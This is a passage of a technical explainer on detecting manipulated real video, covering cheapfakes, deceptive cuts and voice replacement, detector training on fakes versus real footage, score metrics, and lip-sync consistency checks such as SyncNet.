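# Detecting manipulated real footage by checking sound, picture and caption against each other

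## What cheapfakes and partial edits are, and where they leave evidence

Manipulated real footage is video that a camera recorded and someone later cut, dubbed, altered or relabelled so that it misleads. It differs from fully synthetic video, which comes entirely from a generator, a program that synthesises a voice, a face or a whole scene. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, for example with a false caption, a swapped soundtrack, a cut or a change of speed. A partial edit changes a short stretch of an otherwise real recording, for example by replacing one word, and can be made with or without AI. An edit can be both, as when someone uses ordinary editing software to cut one word out of a speech.

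Researchers detect such material in four main ways. They train software on labelled examples of fakes, check the voice against the speaker's mouth movements and usual way of talking, compare the caption with the speech and the picture, or look for the original footage. Here, a caption is any text that tells viewers what they are watching, including post text, headlines, on-screen text and subtitles.

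The word cheapfake dates from 2019. In May of that year, altered videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook. One was a genuine speech, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. On 29 May, in *About That Pelosi Video*, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) wrote of frauds "now sometimes called cheapfakes or shallowfakes". The research institute Data & Society, though, credits the word to Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), which it published that September.

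Paris and Donovan defined a cheap fake by its cost, as one that needs only accessible software or none at all. Their examples run from Photoshop to lookalikes and relabelled footage. Aneja, Riegler and colleagues (2021), in *MMSys'21 Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes*, a competition for detection software, instead defined it as a fake made without AI. In 2019 the two definitions would have covered much the same things. Generative tools have since become cheap too, and the no-AI definition has remained the useful one for people who build detectors because it concerns the kind of mark a manipulation might leave.

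### One press conference, four manipulations

In an invented clip of about ten seconds, a transport minister stands at a lectern and says, "Good morning. If parliament ends the subsidy, we will raise fares in May. Parliament voted last night, and fares will not rise." Four people want viewers to believe that fares are going up.

In one kind of cheapfake, someone posts a real clip with a false caption, such as "Minister confirms fare rise". The clip is unedited, so it has no traces, which are the marks that editing or synthesis leaves in picture or sound. The evidence is that the caption disagrees with the speech. A consistency check, which tests whether two parts of a post agree, could detect this.

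The same trick is harder to catch if only the date in the caption is false. Suppose parliament does end the subsidy a year later, and someone reposts the old clip as "the minister this morning" to make her look like a liar. The caption, speech and picture now agree, and only the original with its date exposes the lie. This is out-of-context media, unaltered footage presented as showing another event, place, date or person. In The Fulcrum's *The Misinformation We're Missing*, James Law, editor-in-chief of the news agency Storyful, describes genuine 2024 footage of President Zelensky signing artillery shells at a US factory, which later circulated with the false claim that the shells were going to Israel. The shells' appearance doesn't show where they were going. People are bad at spotting such mismatches without outside help. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (Aneja,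 Midoglu and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which participants who couldn't use search engines judged correctly about 65% of the time whether a caption belonged to its photograph, when guessing would get 50%.

The next person keeps the genuine picture of the minister but replaces the voice with a cloned one that announces the fare rise. Evidence could include traces of synthesis in the sound, lips that do not fit the words, differences from the minister's voice in other recordings, or the original soundtrack. If a human impersonator supplied the voice, there would be no synthesis traces, but the lips would still not fit. The German broadcaster DW describes videos that add AI voice-overs to authentic footage of politicians to announce invented policies, such as fines for people who go out while off sick. Lip checks don't help when such a voice-over poses as a narrator's, because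 nobody expects it to match the politician's mouth, and genuine news reports often run narration over silent footage.

A deceptive cut needs no new material. If an editor removes "If parliament ends the subsidy" and stops the clip after "May", the minister says "Good morning. We will raise fares in May." Every frame and syllable is genuine, the voice fits the lips, and a caption announcing a fare rise agrees with the speech. The remaining evidence is the join, where her head may jump or the background noise may break off, and the original recording, which still contains the missing seconds. The editor can cover the join with a shot of the audience, and ending the clip early leaves no join.

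Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation*, found signs that this last form is common. They annotated 2,044 videos that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated, and many of the deceptive time edits were at the very end of the clip, which they interpreted as truncation. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark of video misinformation, separates omission from reordering and montage. Reordering would also work here, producing "Parliament voted last night, and we will raise fares in May."

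The last person changes one word, "not" to "now", so that the minister ends with "Parliament voted last night, and fares will now rise." A voice cloner supplies the word. Because "now" ends with rounded lips, unlike "not", the editor also uses lip redrawing, software that regenerates the mouth to match a new soundtrack. All but a fraction of a second of the clip is genuine. The edit may leave traces, but only in that brief stretch of sound and a small patch of the picture, and the software is designed to make the voice and mouth match.

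When only part of a clip has been edited, a verdict on the whole clip is of limited use to a fact-checker, who also needs localisation, which means finding the seconds someone altered. In Yang and colleagues' collection, more than 80% of the videos with visual manipulation had it in a single segment.

Other papers classify these cases differently. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (Li, Ai and Hassan, 2025) would class the reposted clip as "false context", the selective cut as "misleading content" and the replaced voice as "manipulated content". In *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators first asked whether AI had made or heavily edited a video, and only then whether someone had tampered with its text, picture or sound. A cloned voice over real footage could fall under either heading, which is a problem when counting how many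 videos belong to each.

### What a detector examines and what it learns from

Detectors differ both in what they examine and in what they are trained on. A detector can look for traces of manipulation or check whether sound, picture and caption agree. It can be trained on labelled examples of both real and manipulated media, or on real footage only, in which case it learns what genuine recordings look and sound like and flags departures from that. Either kind of training can go with either kind of examination, though discussions often assume that consistency checks never use examples of fakes.

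Specialised image detectors learn from fakes which traces to look for. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three of them, SPAI, RINE and BFree, all trained on the output of earlier image generators.

By contrast, the baseline that Aneja and colleagues supplied to their 2021 competition was trained without any labelled misleading posts. Its training data were about 160,000 web pictures and the captions published with them. Training treated each picture's own caption as a match and a random caption from another picture as a mismatch, and the model learned which words go with which objects. In the test, the model received a picture and two captions that had circulated with it. If both captions referred to the same object but differed in meaning, the output was "out of context". The model was 82% accurate on 1,000 test pictures. Because the random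 captions created artificial mismatches, the description "real footage only" fits this training data only partly.

| | Trained on fakes | Trained on real footage only |
|---|---|---|
| **Examines traces** | Learns marks of synthesis from labelled real and AI-generated pictures (the three detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested) | Learns how an unedited recording sounds, and flags the second in which the background noise changes |
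| **Examines agreement** | Learns from genuine and dubbed speeches how voice and lips differ after dubbing | Learns which captions go with which pictures (the baseline from Aneja and colleagues) |

This separation helps diagnose why a detector fails. Suppose a lip checker trained on dubs from one program fails on dubs from another. That is a failure of generalisation, the ability to work on manipulations, generators or sources absent from the training data. The fault may lie with the training examples, even if comparing voice with lips is a good idea. The detector may have learned a shortcut, an accidental difference between the real and fake examples, such as a short silence at the start of every dubbed file. Training only on real footage prevents this kind of shortcut, but the resulting detector is prone to flagging genuine footage that is merely unusual, such as a recording made with a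 bad microphone or a heavily compressed upload.

### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors output a score, and a person picks the threshold above which a clip counts as suspicious. Suppose a detector scores ten clips from 0 to 100. The five fakes get 95, 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the five real clips get 70, 40, 20, 15 and 5.

| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy |
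|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% |
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| 75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the same in every row, but a newsroom would want a very different row from a platform that deletes posts automatically.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Ten clips, five fake and five real, give 25 pairs of one fake and one real clip. The fake has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 88%. If a platform's compression halves every score, the order of the clips and the AUC stay the same, but at a threshold of 50 the detector flags nothing and its accuracy drops to 50%. A high AUC therefore means that a good threshold exists for that set of clips, but the right threshold for new uploads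 may be different.

Chrysidis and colleagues' image test shows the same pattern as the table. It used about 21,700 pictures, half AI-generated and half real but miscaptioned. The general-purpose models GPT-5-mini and Gemma 3 both reached about 70% accuracy. GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the AI pictures and raised false alarms on 15% of the real ones, while Gemma 3 caught 70% and raised false alarms on 31%.

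False alarms are a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where fakes make up less than half of pictures. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures were AI-generated, GPT-5-mini at these rates would flag 55 of them along with nearly 1,500 real ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be wrong.

Some published figures don't measure false alarms. Zeng and colleagues report results by type of deception for FakeAgent, their system that combines AI analysis of a video with evidence from the web. It caught 93% of AI-generated videos, 81% of those with tampered sound and 46% of those with tampered or spliced pictures. The drop from 93% to 46% is informative, but each of these categories contains only misinformation, so a program that flagged every video would score 100% on all of them.

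### How common each kind is

The largest recent count, by Chrysidis and colleagues, uses Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. They collected notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that mentioned video and retrieved the posts, which left 86,131 note-post pairs. Of these, 75.6% concerned real video with a misleading caption, 12.8% AI-generated video and 9.3% edited video.

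The labels came from a keyword search of each note and from Gemma 3, which received the post, the media and the note. Where the two disagreed, the researchers ran the model again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority. They checked a sample of 600 image and video pairs by hand. For video, the hand labels agreed with 91% of the miscaptioned cases, 88% of the edited and 87% of the AI-generated, which is accurate enough to support a gap as wide as 75.6 to 12.8.

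The sample is biased because it contains only what volunteers on one platform noticed and omits posts that had since disappeared. Miscaptioned videos attract slightly more notes per post than AI-generated ones, so counting posts instead of pairs would raise the AI share, probably by a percentage point or two. Pooling five years of data is a larger problem, because AI-generated video rose steeply towards the end of the period, with spikes after the releases of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The current share is therefore likely well above 12.8%. AI-generated videos were also over-represented by a quarter among the 1% of posts with the most engagement.

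*AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of media in fact-checked claims, found that simple methods, especially false context, were still the majority in November 2023. The British fact-checker Full Fact suspected AI in four of its checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted 252 articles on AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,605 fact-checks. That share, 16%, was a record for its network, though the total includes false claims in plain text.

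The gap is narrowest in ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 3,876 claims that 49 organisations checked between January and May 2026. It lists 1,124 cases of old or out-of-context media, compared with 880 cases of AI-generated images, AI-generated video and deepfake video combined. Only 37 claims are labelled "manipulated video". These numbers deserve less weight than the X data because an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned every label, the checks are mostly in English, and the search terms used to collect the sample included "deepfake". The categories for reused media also mix photographs with video.

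None of these figures counts videos with a replaced voice or a single changed word separately. Some of those videos are probably labelled "AI-generated", since that label can also cover real footage. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of British fact-checks, found that videos in which both picture and sound were AI-generated most often used real footage as a template.

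## The case for training detectors on examples of fakes

Most detectors of manipulated video are neural networks that learn from clips labelled real or fake. Supporters of this approach argue that editing and synthesis software leaves traces, many too faint for people to notice, and that a network can learn to find them from labelled clips without anyone describing them in advance. They accept that such detectors often fail on fakes from generators that were absent from training. They blame narrow training data and weak starting networks, and expect wider data and better pretraining (earlier training on a larger, more general task) to fix the problem.

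Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, add that the case for this approach is getting stronger. Some methods look for flaws a person could point to, such as a visible seam around a swapped face, but newer fakes have fewer of them. Meanwhile, detectors that look for faint traces in the signal have become more accurate.

### From a clip to a verdict

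Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, built a deliberately simple detector called SIMBA, which has the parts that most audio-visual detectors share. It processes a clip in this order:

1. A face-finding program locates the speaker's face, and the software cuts it out of each frame and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. SIMBA uses 16 frames, taking every fifth one, so at 25 frames per second a sample spans about three seconds.
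2. The software turns the sound into a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one side, pitch along the other and loudness as brightness.
3. Two encoders, networks that condense their input into a list of numbers, process the faces and the spectrogram separately. Each produces 256 numbers. The picture encoder starts from a network that had already learned to recognise human actions in video.
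4. SIMBA joins the two lists, and a further layer condenses the resulting 512 numbers to 256.
5. A classifier turns those 256 numbers into a probability that the clip is fake.

During training, the software compares each probability with the clip's label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right answer. If a clip is fake and the detector puts the probability of a fake at 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, some twenty times as large. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of clips. SIMBA adds up three such losses, one for the picture, one for the sound and one for both together, so each encoder has to learn something useful by itself.

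The network learns whatever lowers the loss, without being told about lips, joins or cloned voices. That can include shortcuts, such as the silence at the start of the cloned soundtracks in the field's best-known dataset. Cropping to the face is also a drawback for detecting cheapfakes, because it removes on-screen text and the background, where a join may show.

### What FakeAVCeleb contains

That dataset comes from *FakeAVCeleb* (2021) by Khalid, Tariq and colleagues. They picked 500 clips, one per celebrity, from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of YouTube interviews. The clips average 7.8 seconds, and each has a single uncovered face, centred in the picture, speaking English. They then applied four generators. FaceSwap and FSGAN put another person's face on the speaker, Wav2Lip redraws the mouth to fit a soundtrack, and SV2TTS clones a voice from a few seconds of speech. Together, the mixes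 of real and fake sound and picture come to 20,000 videos, 19,500 of them fake:

| | Real sound | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Real picture** | 500 | 500 |
| **Altered picture** | 9,000 | 10,000 |

For the 500 clips with a real picture and a cloned voice, Khalid and colleagues transcribed each person's words and used SV2TTS to speak the same text. The cloned speech has different timing, so the lips no longer match it. This resembles the case of the minister with the replaced voice, except that the words stay the same. In the largest group of clips, Wav2Lip fits the mouth to the cloned voice.

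The dataset has 39 fakes for every real clip, so a program that labelled every clip fake would be right 97.5% of the time. Developers compensate by sampling the real clips more often during training, or by adding more from VoxCeleb2. The lack of variety among the fakes is harder to fix. All the fake sound comes from one voice-cloning tool, and no clip was faked by deceptive cutting, by changing a single word or by using a human impersonator.

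FakeAVCeleb was difficult at first. In 2021 Khalid and colleagues tested eight detectors that examine single frames, and their AUCs ranged from 49% to 73%. The dataset now barely distinguishes good detectors from better ones. *Less is More* (2026) reports an AUC of 99.9% for its detector, DAV-Det, using the usual split of 70% of the videos for training and validation and 30% for testing.

### Learning from real talking faces first

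Labelled fakes are scarce and go out of date, while real footage of people talking is plentiful. Some researchers therefore train detectors in two stages, first on real footage and then on fakes.

*Leveraging Real Talking Faces via Self-Supervision for Robust Forgery Detection* (Haliassos, Mira and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called RealForensics. Its first training stage uses 500,000 unlabelled clips of people talking. One network receives the picture and another the sound. Each has a "teacher", a slowly changing copy whose weights are a running average of the network's own. For every frame, the picture network has to predict the sound teacher's output, and vice versa. The networks can only succeed by extracting what voice and face have in common, such as the sounds being spoken, the emotion and the speaker's identity.

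The second stage drops the sound and trains the picture network on labelled clips, with 256 real ones for every 32 fakes in a batch. The network learns to classify every clip as real or fake and, for the real ones, to keep reproducing the output of the first-stage teacher. The second task discourages it from losing what it learned about how faces behave and memorising the marks left by a few generators instead.

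Haliassos and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes from four face-manipulation methods, and tested on fakes from two newer methods. The plain network, without the first stage, was 82% accurate on one and 83% on the other. Starting from the first-stage weights raised both figures to 95%, and adding the second task raised them to 97%. Giving the plain network extra real clips without the learning from sound helped much less.

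Those two tests were easier than they look, because the newer methods had altered videos from FaceForensics++, so the footage was familiar even though the manipulation was new. On Celeb-DF-v2, a separate face-swap collection, the first stage and second task together raised AUC from 69% to 87%. On a subset of DFDC, the dataset of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, they raised it from 68% to only 76%. RealForensics also can't detect a replaced voice, because the finished detector doesn't use the sound.

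*AVFF* (Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024) uses both sound and picture. Its first stage trains only on real videos. It divides a 3.2-second clip into eight slices of time, then hides the picture in half of them and the sound in the other half. The network has to predict each hidden slice from the other stream and then rebuild the original clip. A separate loss pulls the representations of matching sound and picture together and pushes mismatched ones apart. In the second stage, a classifier trained on FakeAVCeleb receives what the network extracted from each stream and what it predicted for that stream from the other. In a dubbed clip, the two should differ.

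AVFF reached an AUC of 99.1% on FakeAVCeleb. When Oorloff and colleagues removed the step in which each stream fills the gaps in the other, the AUC fell to 93.1%. This is their most direct evidence that learning from sound and picture together helps. Their comparison with rivals is less convincing. They report 94.6% for RealForensics, but Klemt and colleagues got 99.96% from it on the same kind of split, so most of that gap may come from differences in set-up. On other datasets AVFF's lead was about two points, with 95.5% against 93.6% on KoDF, a Korean dataset, and 86.2% against 83.7% on a subset of DFDC.

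Oorloff and colleagues also trained AVFF with one category of FakeAVCeleb left out at a time and tested it on that category. It scored at least 92% on all five. The test came from earlier work, and Klemt and colleagues point out a leak in it. The categories combine the same few tools, so Wav2Lip, for instance, can appear in both the training clips and the supposedly unseen ones. Klemt and colleagues proposed grouping the clips by video method, regardless of the audio, and withholding one group at a time. Clips that combine FaceSwap with Wav2Lip count as FaceSwap, so some Wav2Lip output stays in training even when the Wav2Lip group is withheld. With these groups, the best version of SIMBA averaged 95%, but it scored only 83% when the FaceSwap group was withheld.

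Some later work scales back the training on fakes. *DF-MoE* (2026) starts with the AVFF network already trained on real videos and drops AVFF's second training stage to avoid overfitting, or learning the quirks of the training set. It then adjusts only part of the network on fakes.

### Results on unseen generators and datasets

Yermakov and colleagues went further in the same direction with GenD, a detector that starts from one of three large image networks that other teams had trained on general pictures. They froze nearly all of the network and adjusted only the settings that rescale signals between layers, 0.03% of the total. When they retrained the whole network, it quickly overfitted. They trained only on FaceForensics++, yet the best versions reached AUCs of 96.0% on Celeb-DF-v2, 87.1% on DFDC and 94.5% on FFIW, a dataset of face swaps in varied scenes. RealForensics had reached 87%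 and 76% on the first two, though with a different selection of DFDC videos.

The DFDC figure is probably the fairest of the three. Yermakov and colleagues chose training settings using a validation set that included other videos from FFIW and from a successor to Celeb-DF-v2, so those collections were not entirely new to the process. The rise of about eleven points on DFDC from the same small training set is good evidence for the claim about pretraining. However, GenD works on single frames without sound. If someone changed the minister's "not" to "now" and redrew her lips, GenD would have only her mouth as evidence, and it averages its verdict over 32 frames spread across the clip.

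Each fake in FaceForensics++ comes from a real video that is also in the set, so the two differ little apart from the manipulation. Yermakov and colleagues found that training on such pairs was essential for generalisation. When real and fake clips come from unrelated sources, the network can learn to recognise the source instead of the manipulation.

In *MOZAIC*, the most recent test of detectors that use both sound and picture, Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) made 137,745 clips from interviews with 1,000 people, using three video generators and one voice converter. They tested whether detectors could tell if the picture, the sound, both or neither was fake. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

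Their results strongly support training detectors on labelled fakes. The best of twelve general-purpose AI models without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right answer for 35.6% of clips and recognised only 7.5% of those in which just the voice was fake. Another of the twelve, Qwen2.5-Omni, improved from 19.6% to 83.4% after training on labelled clips. PE-AV, a network pretrained on large numbers of matching sounds and pictures, reached 98.4%.

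Raza and colleagues then retrained the detectors without any clips from FaceFusion and tested them on its output. FaceFusion replaces the inner face and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages over the four answers and penalises both missed cases and wrong calls.

| Detector | FaceFusion in training | FaceFusion left out |
|---|---|---|
| PE-AV | 98.6% | 76.9% |
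| HAVIC | 79.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 78.9% | 48.3% |

Leaving either of the other two video generators, which redraw the whole frame, out of training lowered PE-AV's score by less than one point. Both belong to the Wan2.2 family, so training on one may well have taught the network the marks of the other, and the small drop may not mean that it generalises well. FaceFusion, the only face-swapper in the set, is the closest of the three to the manipulations that matter here, since it leaves most of the frame as real footage. The test doesn't show how the detectors would do with an unfamiliar voice, because Raza and colleagues used the same voice converter throughout training and testing.

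Supporters of wider data would say three video generators are far too few. The ScaleDF paper, which introduces a collection of 5.8 million real images and 8.8 million fakes made with 102 methods, argues that detection improves as a power law with the amount and diversity of fake training data. Under such a law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, so each further gain takes more data but progress doesn't stop. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (2025), a set of 2.1 million videos, added voice cloners and lip-redrawing tools because detectors had learned the low-level marks left by the few tools in its predecessor.

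Two results from 2026 count against the simple version of this argument. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector trained on a set that included 2.3 million face forgeries. Adding about 14 million samples from ScaleDF lowered its AUC on deepfakes by 4.9% in relative terms. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) reports a detector trained on 25,000 of ScaleDF's real images and an equal number of fakes, each made by blending a real face with an altered copy of itself. Its training set contained no actual deepfakes, but it averaged an AUC of 91.3% and beat detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Variety seems to matter more than volume, and variety in the real footage may matter as much as variety in the fakes.

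A less demanding option is to update a detector when new fakes appear. In *Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection*, Abolhasani, Ramezani and Rabiee (2026) first trained a detector on FakeAVCeleb. Adding a small portion of each of three unfamiliar datasets to its training raised its AUC on them by 4.09%, 17.94% and 0.5%. This only works once someone has collected and labelled examples of the new fakes, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes in its review of benchmarks that laboratory data differ greatly from circulating media.

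### A real voice over a real face

Suppose someone replaces the sound of the minister's press conference with a recording of her saying "we will raise fares" at another event, or with the voice of a human impersonator. Training on examples from more voice cloners won't help a detector catch this clip, because no part of it is synthetic. The same is true of unedited footage with a false caption, the most common kind in the Community Notes count.

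Part of the difficulty is what dataset makers choose to label as fake. DFDC labels a video fake if another person's voice has replaced the original, which Khalid and colleagues list among the dataset's problems. Raza and colleagues go by the speaker's identity instead. They passed genuine voices through a vocoder, software that rebuilds sound from a spectrogram, and still labelled them real, so that detectors couldn't rely on traces of the vocoder. This is a sensible precaution, but under the same rule, real footage of the minister dubbed with the minister's own words from another day would also be labelled real.

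AVFF compares voice and face, so it should have a better chance. But Oorloff and colleagues list mismatched or lagging sound among the cases they expect to be difficult, along with several speakers in one video and hands or masks over the face.

Supporters reply that the training set should include such splices, labelled "fake". Anyone with real footage can make them with little effort. Wei and Li (2026), in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes*, tried a version of this with three kinds of edit. The first shifts the speaker's face by two frames for between half a second and a second and a half, and blends it into the original. The second does the same to the sound, with a shift of 0.02 to 0.05 seconds. The third replaces a single frame and its sound with the most similar-looking moment from half a second to a second away in the same video. Voice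 and lips still agree after this third edit, so the detector has to find the jump.

Wei and Li added these clips to the training data of AVH-Align, an existing detector that measures how well voice and lips line up, alongside the real and fake videos of FakeAVCeleb. On AV-Deepfake1M, whose fakes have short AI edits that change what a person says, AUC rose from 57.7% to 73.2%. On FakeAVCeleb, it fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%. In a separate experiment without any AI-made fakes in training, leaving out the single-frame splices lowered performance by about ten points on AV-Deepfake1M but had little effect elsewhere. That fits the idea that these splices teach a detector to find short edits.

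A score of 73% is far too low for a usable tool. The fakes in Wei and Li's test sets are also all AI-made, so these figures don't measure how often the detector would catch audio from one genuine speech laid over video of another. It would probably do fairly well when the mouth is visible, because a different speech differs from the lip movements far more than a two-frame shift does. False alarms are a more likely problem. At 25 frames per second, two frames last 80 milliseconds, and the sound in genuine uploads can run early or late by about that much. A detector trained to treat small mismatches as fakes may not distinguish this constant lag from a shift in the middle of a clip.

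## The case for checking voice against mouth and speaker

In genuine footage the speaker's mouth shapes the sound, so voice and lips agree. Someone who lays a different recording over the transport minister's press conference breaks that agreement, even if the recording is of her own voice and no part of the result is synthetic. Supporters of consistency checks therefore want detectors to learn from real footage how voice, lips and speaker match. Such a detector could flag a mismatch without training on fakes, and it would not fail just because a fake came from a new generator. Feng, Chen and Owens (2023), in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*, add the practical reason that no collection of labelled fakes covers everything a forger might do.

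Checking voice against mouth and speaker is meant to catch replaced voices, redrawn mouths and impersonators. It misses false captions and deceptive cuts, because the speech in them still matches the speaker's mouth.

### Closed lips for M, B and P

The simplest check is whether the speaker's lips close on M, B and P. A phoneme is a distinct sound of a language, and a viseme is the mouth shape that goes with it. Most visemes vary with emphasis and volume, but M, B and P always require closed lips in ordinary speech. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (2020), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues noticed that lip-redrawing software often left the mouth slightly open on these sounds.

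The researchers transcribed each video with a speech recogniser, corrected the transcript by hand and used an alignment program to find when each M, B and P began. For each sound, they checked the six frames around that moment, a fifth of a second, for one with closed lips. The sound in a genuine upload can run early or late throughout, which would otherwise look like evidence of forgery, so they also shifted the whole soundtrack by up to a second in either direction and kept the position that gave the most closed lips. For four fakes from Instagram and YouTube, this raised the share of correct mouth shapes from 45.5% to 90.9%.

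| Footage | M, B and P sounds | Lips closed |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1,582 | 99.7% |
| Mouth redrawn to fit a new recording | 2,323 | 76.8% |
| Short passages changed by typing new words | 57 | 70.2% |
| Longer passages changed by typing new words | 166 | 18.7% |
| Fakes from Instagram and YouTube | 66 | 90.9% |

Genuine speakers almost never leave their mouths open on an M, B or P, so even a few such mismatches are strong evidence of manipulation. The originals had one of these sounds about 0.7 times a second. The four online fakes had a mismatch only about once in 20 seconds, so a ten-second clip of that quality would probably contain none. With 30 seconds of footage and a person judging the frames, Agarwal and colleagues caught about 97% of the fakes with short typed changes and 98% of those with mouths redrawn to fit a new recording. They wrongly flagged 4% of the originals.

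They also automated the judgement in two ways that needed no fakes for training. One program measures brightness along a vertical line through the mouth. When the lips are open, the line crosses skin, teeth and the dark inside of the mouth, so the brightness varies. When they are closed, it stays nearly even. The other is a network trained on 15,600 hand-labelled frames of Barack Obama. On the short typed edits, which show people other than Obama, the network caught 81% at 30 seconds and the brightness program caught 93%. Shrinking the frames to half size and enlarging them again cut the brightness program's accuracy at telling open from closed mouths to 84%, though a person could still see the gap between the lips.

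The minister's altered sentence, "fares will now rise", contains no M, B or P, so even a badly redrawn mouth would pass a check that the lips close on those sounds.

Checking more sounds is the obvious remedy, and better fakes are another reason to try it. *NPVForensics* (2023) describes fakes in which M, B and P match the lips well, and proposes looking at the remaining sounds, which forgers cannot reshape perfectly. *PIA* (2025) also includes sounds such as K, which involve little lip movement. Checking these sounds is harder than checking for closed lips because other mouth shapes vary and blend into those of neighbouring sounds. Writing a rule for each one is impractical, so most later work lets a network learn the relationship.

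### SyncNet: matching short clips of sound and mouth

The best-known such network, SyncNet, grew out of a problem in television. Broadcast sound can be out of step with the picture by several hundred milliseconds, and viewers start to notice when it is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. Chung and Zisserman built SyncNet, described in *Out of time*, to measure this error from the programme alone.

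SyncNet has two encoders. One receives five greyscale frames of the mouth, covering 0.2 seconds, and the other receives 0.2 seconds of sound. Each produces a list of 256 numbers. The score is the distance between the two lists, and a smaller distance means a better match.

Chung and Zisserman trained the network on 606 hours of unlabelled BBC news footage of people talking. Genuine pairs combined a mouth with the sound from the same moment, and false pairs used sound shifted by up to two seconds within the same clip. Both kinds of pair had the same voice and microphone, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising the speaker. The loss is lower when genuine pairs have small distances and false pairs have distances above a set margin. Some of the broadcasts were dubbed, so Chung and Zisserman trained once, discarded the supposedly genuine pairs that matched badly and trained again.

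The software compares each mouth sample with every stretch of sound up to a second earlier or later. If sound and picture are in step, the distance between them has a sharp minimum at zero shift. A clip with a constant lag has an equally sharp minimum at another shift, and a dubbed clip has no clear minimum. A detector can therefore use the gap between the median and smallest distances as a confidence score to tell a harmless delay from a dub. In Chung and Zisserman's examples, the score was about 6 or 7 for matching sound, late or not, and they expected nearly zero for unrelated sound.

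A single 0.2-second sample gave the right timing 81% of the time, with any error too small for a viewer to notice. Averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99%. Many samples contain no speech, and a closed mouth during one pause matches the silence in any other. Averaging solves that problem when the dub lasts the whole clip, but helps much less when only one word has been altered.

SyncNet was a tool for correcting timing, and using it to sort real footage from fake requires a threshold that its training did not set. This can cause severe errors on clips of one to a few seconds. In a test reported in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), SyncNet rejected about three quarters of the genuine short clips.

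### The contrastive formula

SyncNet's loss treats each pair separately. Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022) credit later improvements to multi-way training, in which the network receives one mouth clip and several candidate sounds and has to pick the right one. The version that Feng and colleagues use turns match scores into a probability:

P(i) = exp(s(i, i)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summing over every k from i − τ to i + τ

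Here s(i, k) is the network's match score for mouth frame i and the sound at frame k, and τ is the largest shift considered. The exponential makes every term positive and widens the gaps between scores. P(i) is the share of the total from the sound that accompanied frame i. The training loss is −ln P(i), averaged over all frames.

Suppose that there are only three candidates, the right sound and its two neighbours.

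| | Right frame | Neighbour | Neighbour | Probability of right frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match: scores | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| Clear match: exponentials | 54.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94 |
| Weak match: scores | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | |
| Weak match: exponentials | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 / 10.5 = 0.43 |

The loss is about 0.07 for the clear match and 0.85 for the weak one. Guessing among three candidates would give a probability of 0.33 and a loss of 1.10, so the weak match is only a little better than a guess.

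Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would change neither probability. The formula measures how far the right moment stands out from its neighbours, not how well voice and lips fit. Nearly equal scores could come from a dubbed clip, a genuine pause or a hand in front of the mouth. One frame isn't enough to tell these apart, and the detectors that use the formula differ mainly in how they combine many frames. For instance, in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) train AVH-Align with a close variant of the formula and average the results in a way that gives the worst frames more weight.

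### Which delays are normal

Feng and colleagues start from the fact that real videos are often out of step, usually by the same few frames from beginning to end. They therefore look for delays that change in a way real delays don't. Their detector works as follows:

1. A synchronisation network, which they trained with the contrastive formula, compares each video frame with the sound up to 15 frames earlier or later. At 25 frames a second that is 0.6 seconds each way. The result for every frame is a list of 31 probabilities, one for each possible delay.
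2. A second network goes through the lists for a two-second clip in order and predicts each one from those before it.
3. The software adds up the prediction errors. A high total means that the sequence is unlike those in real footage, and the clip counts as suspicious.

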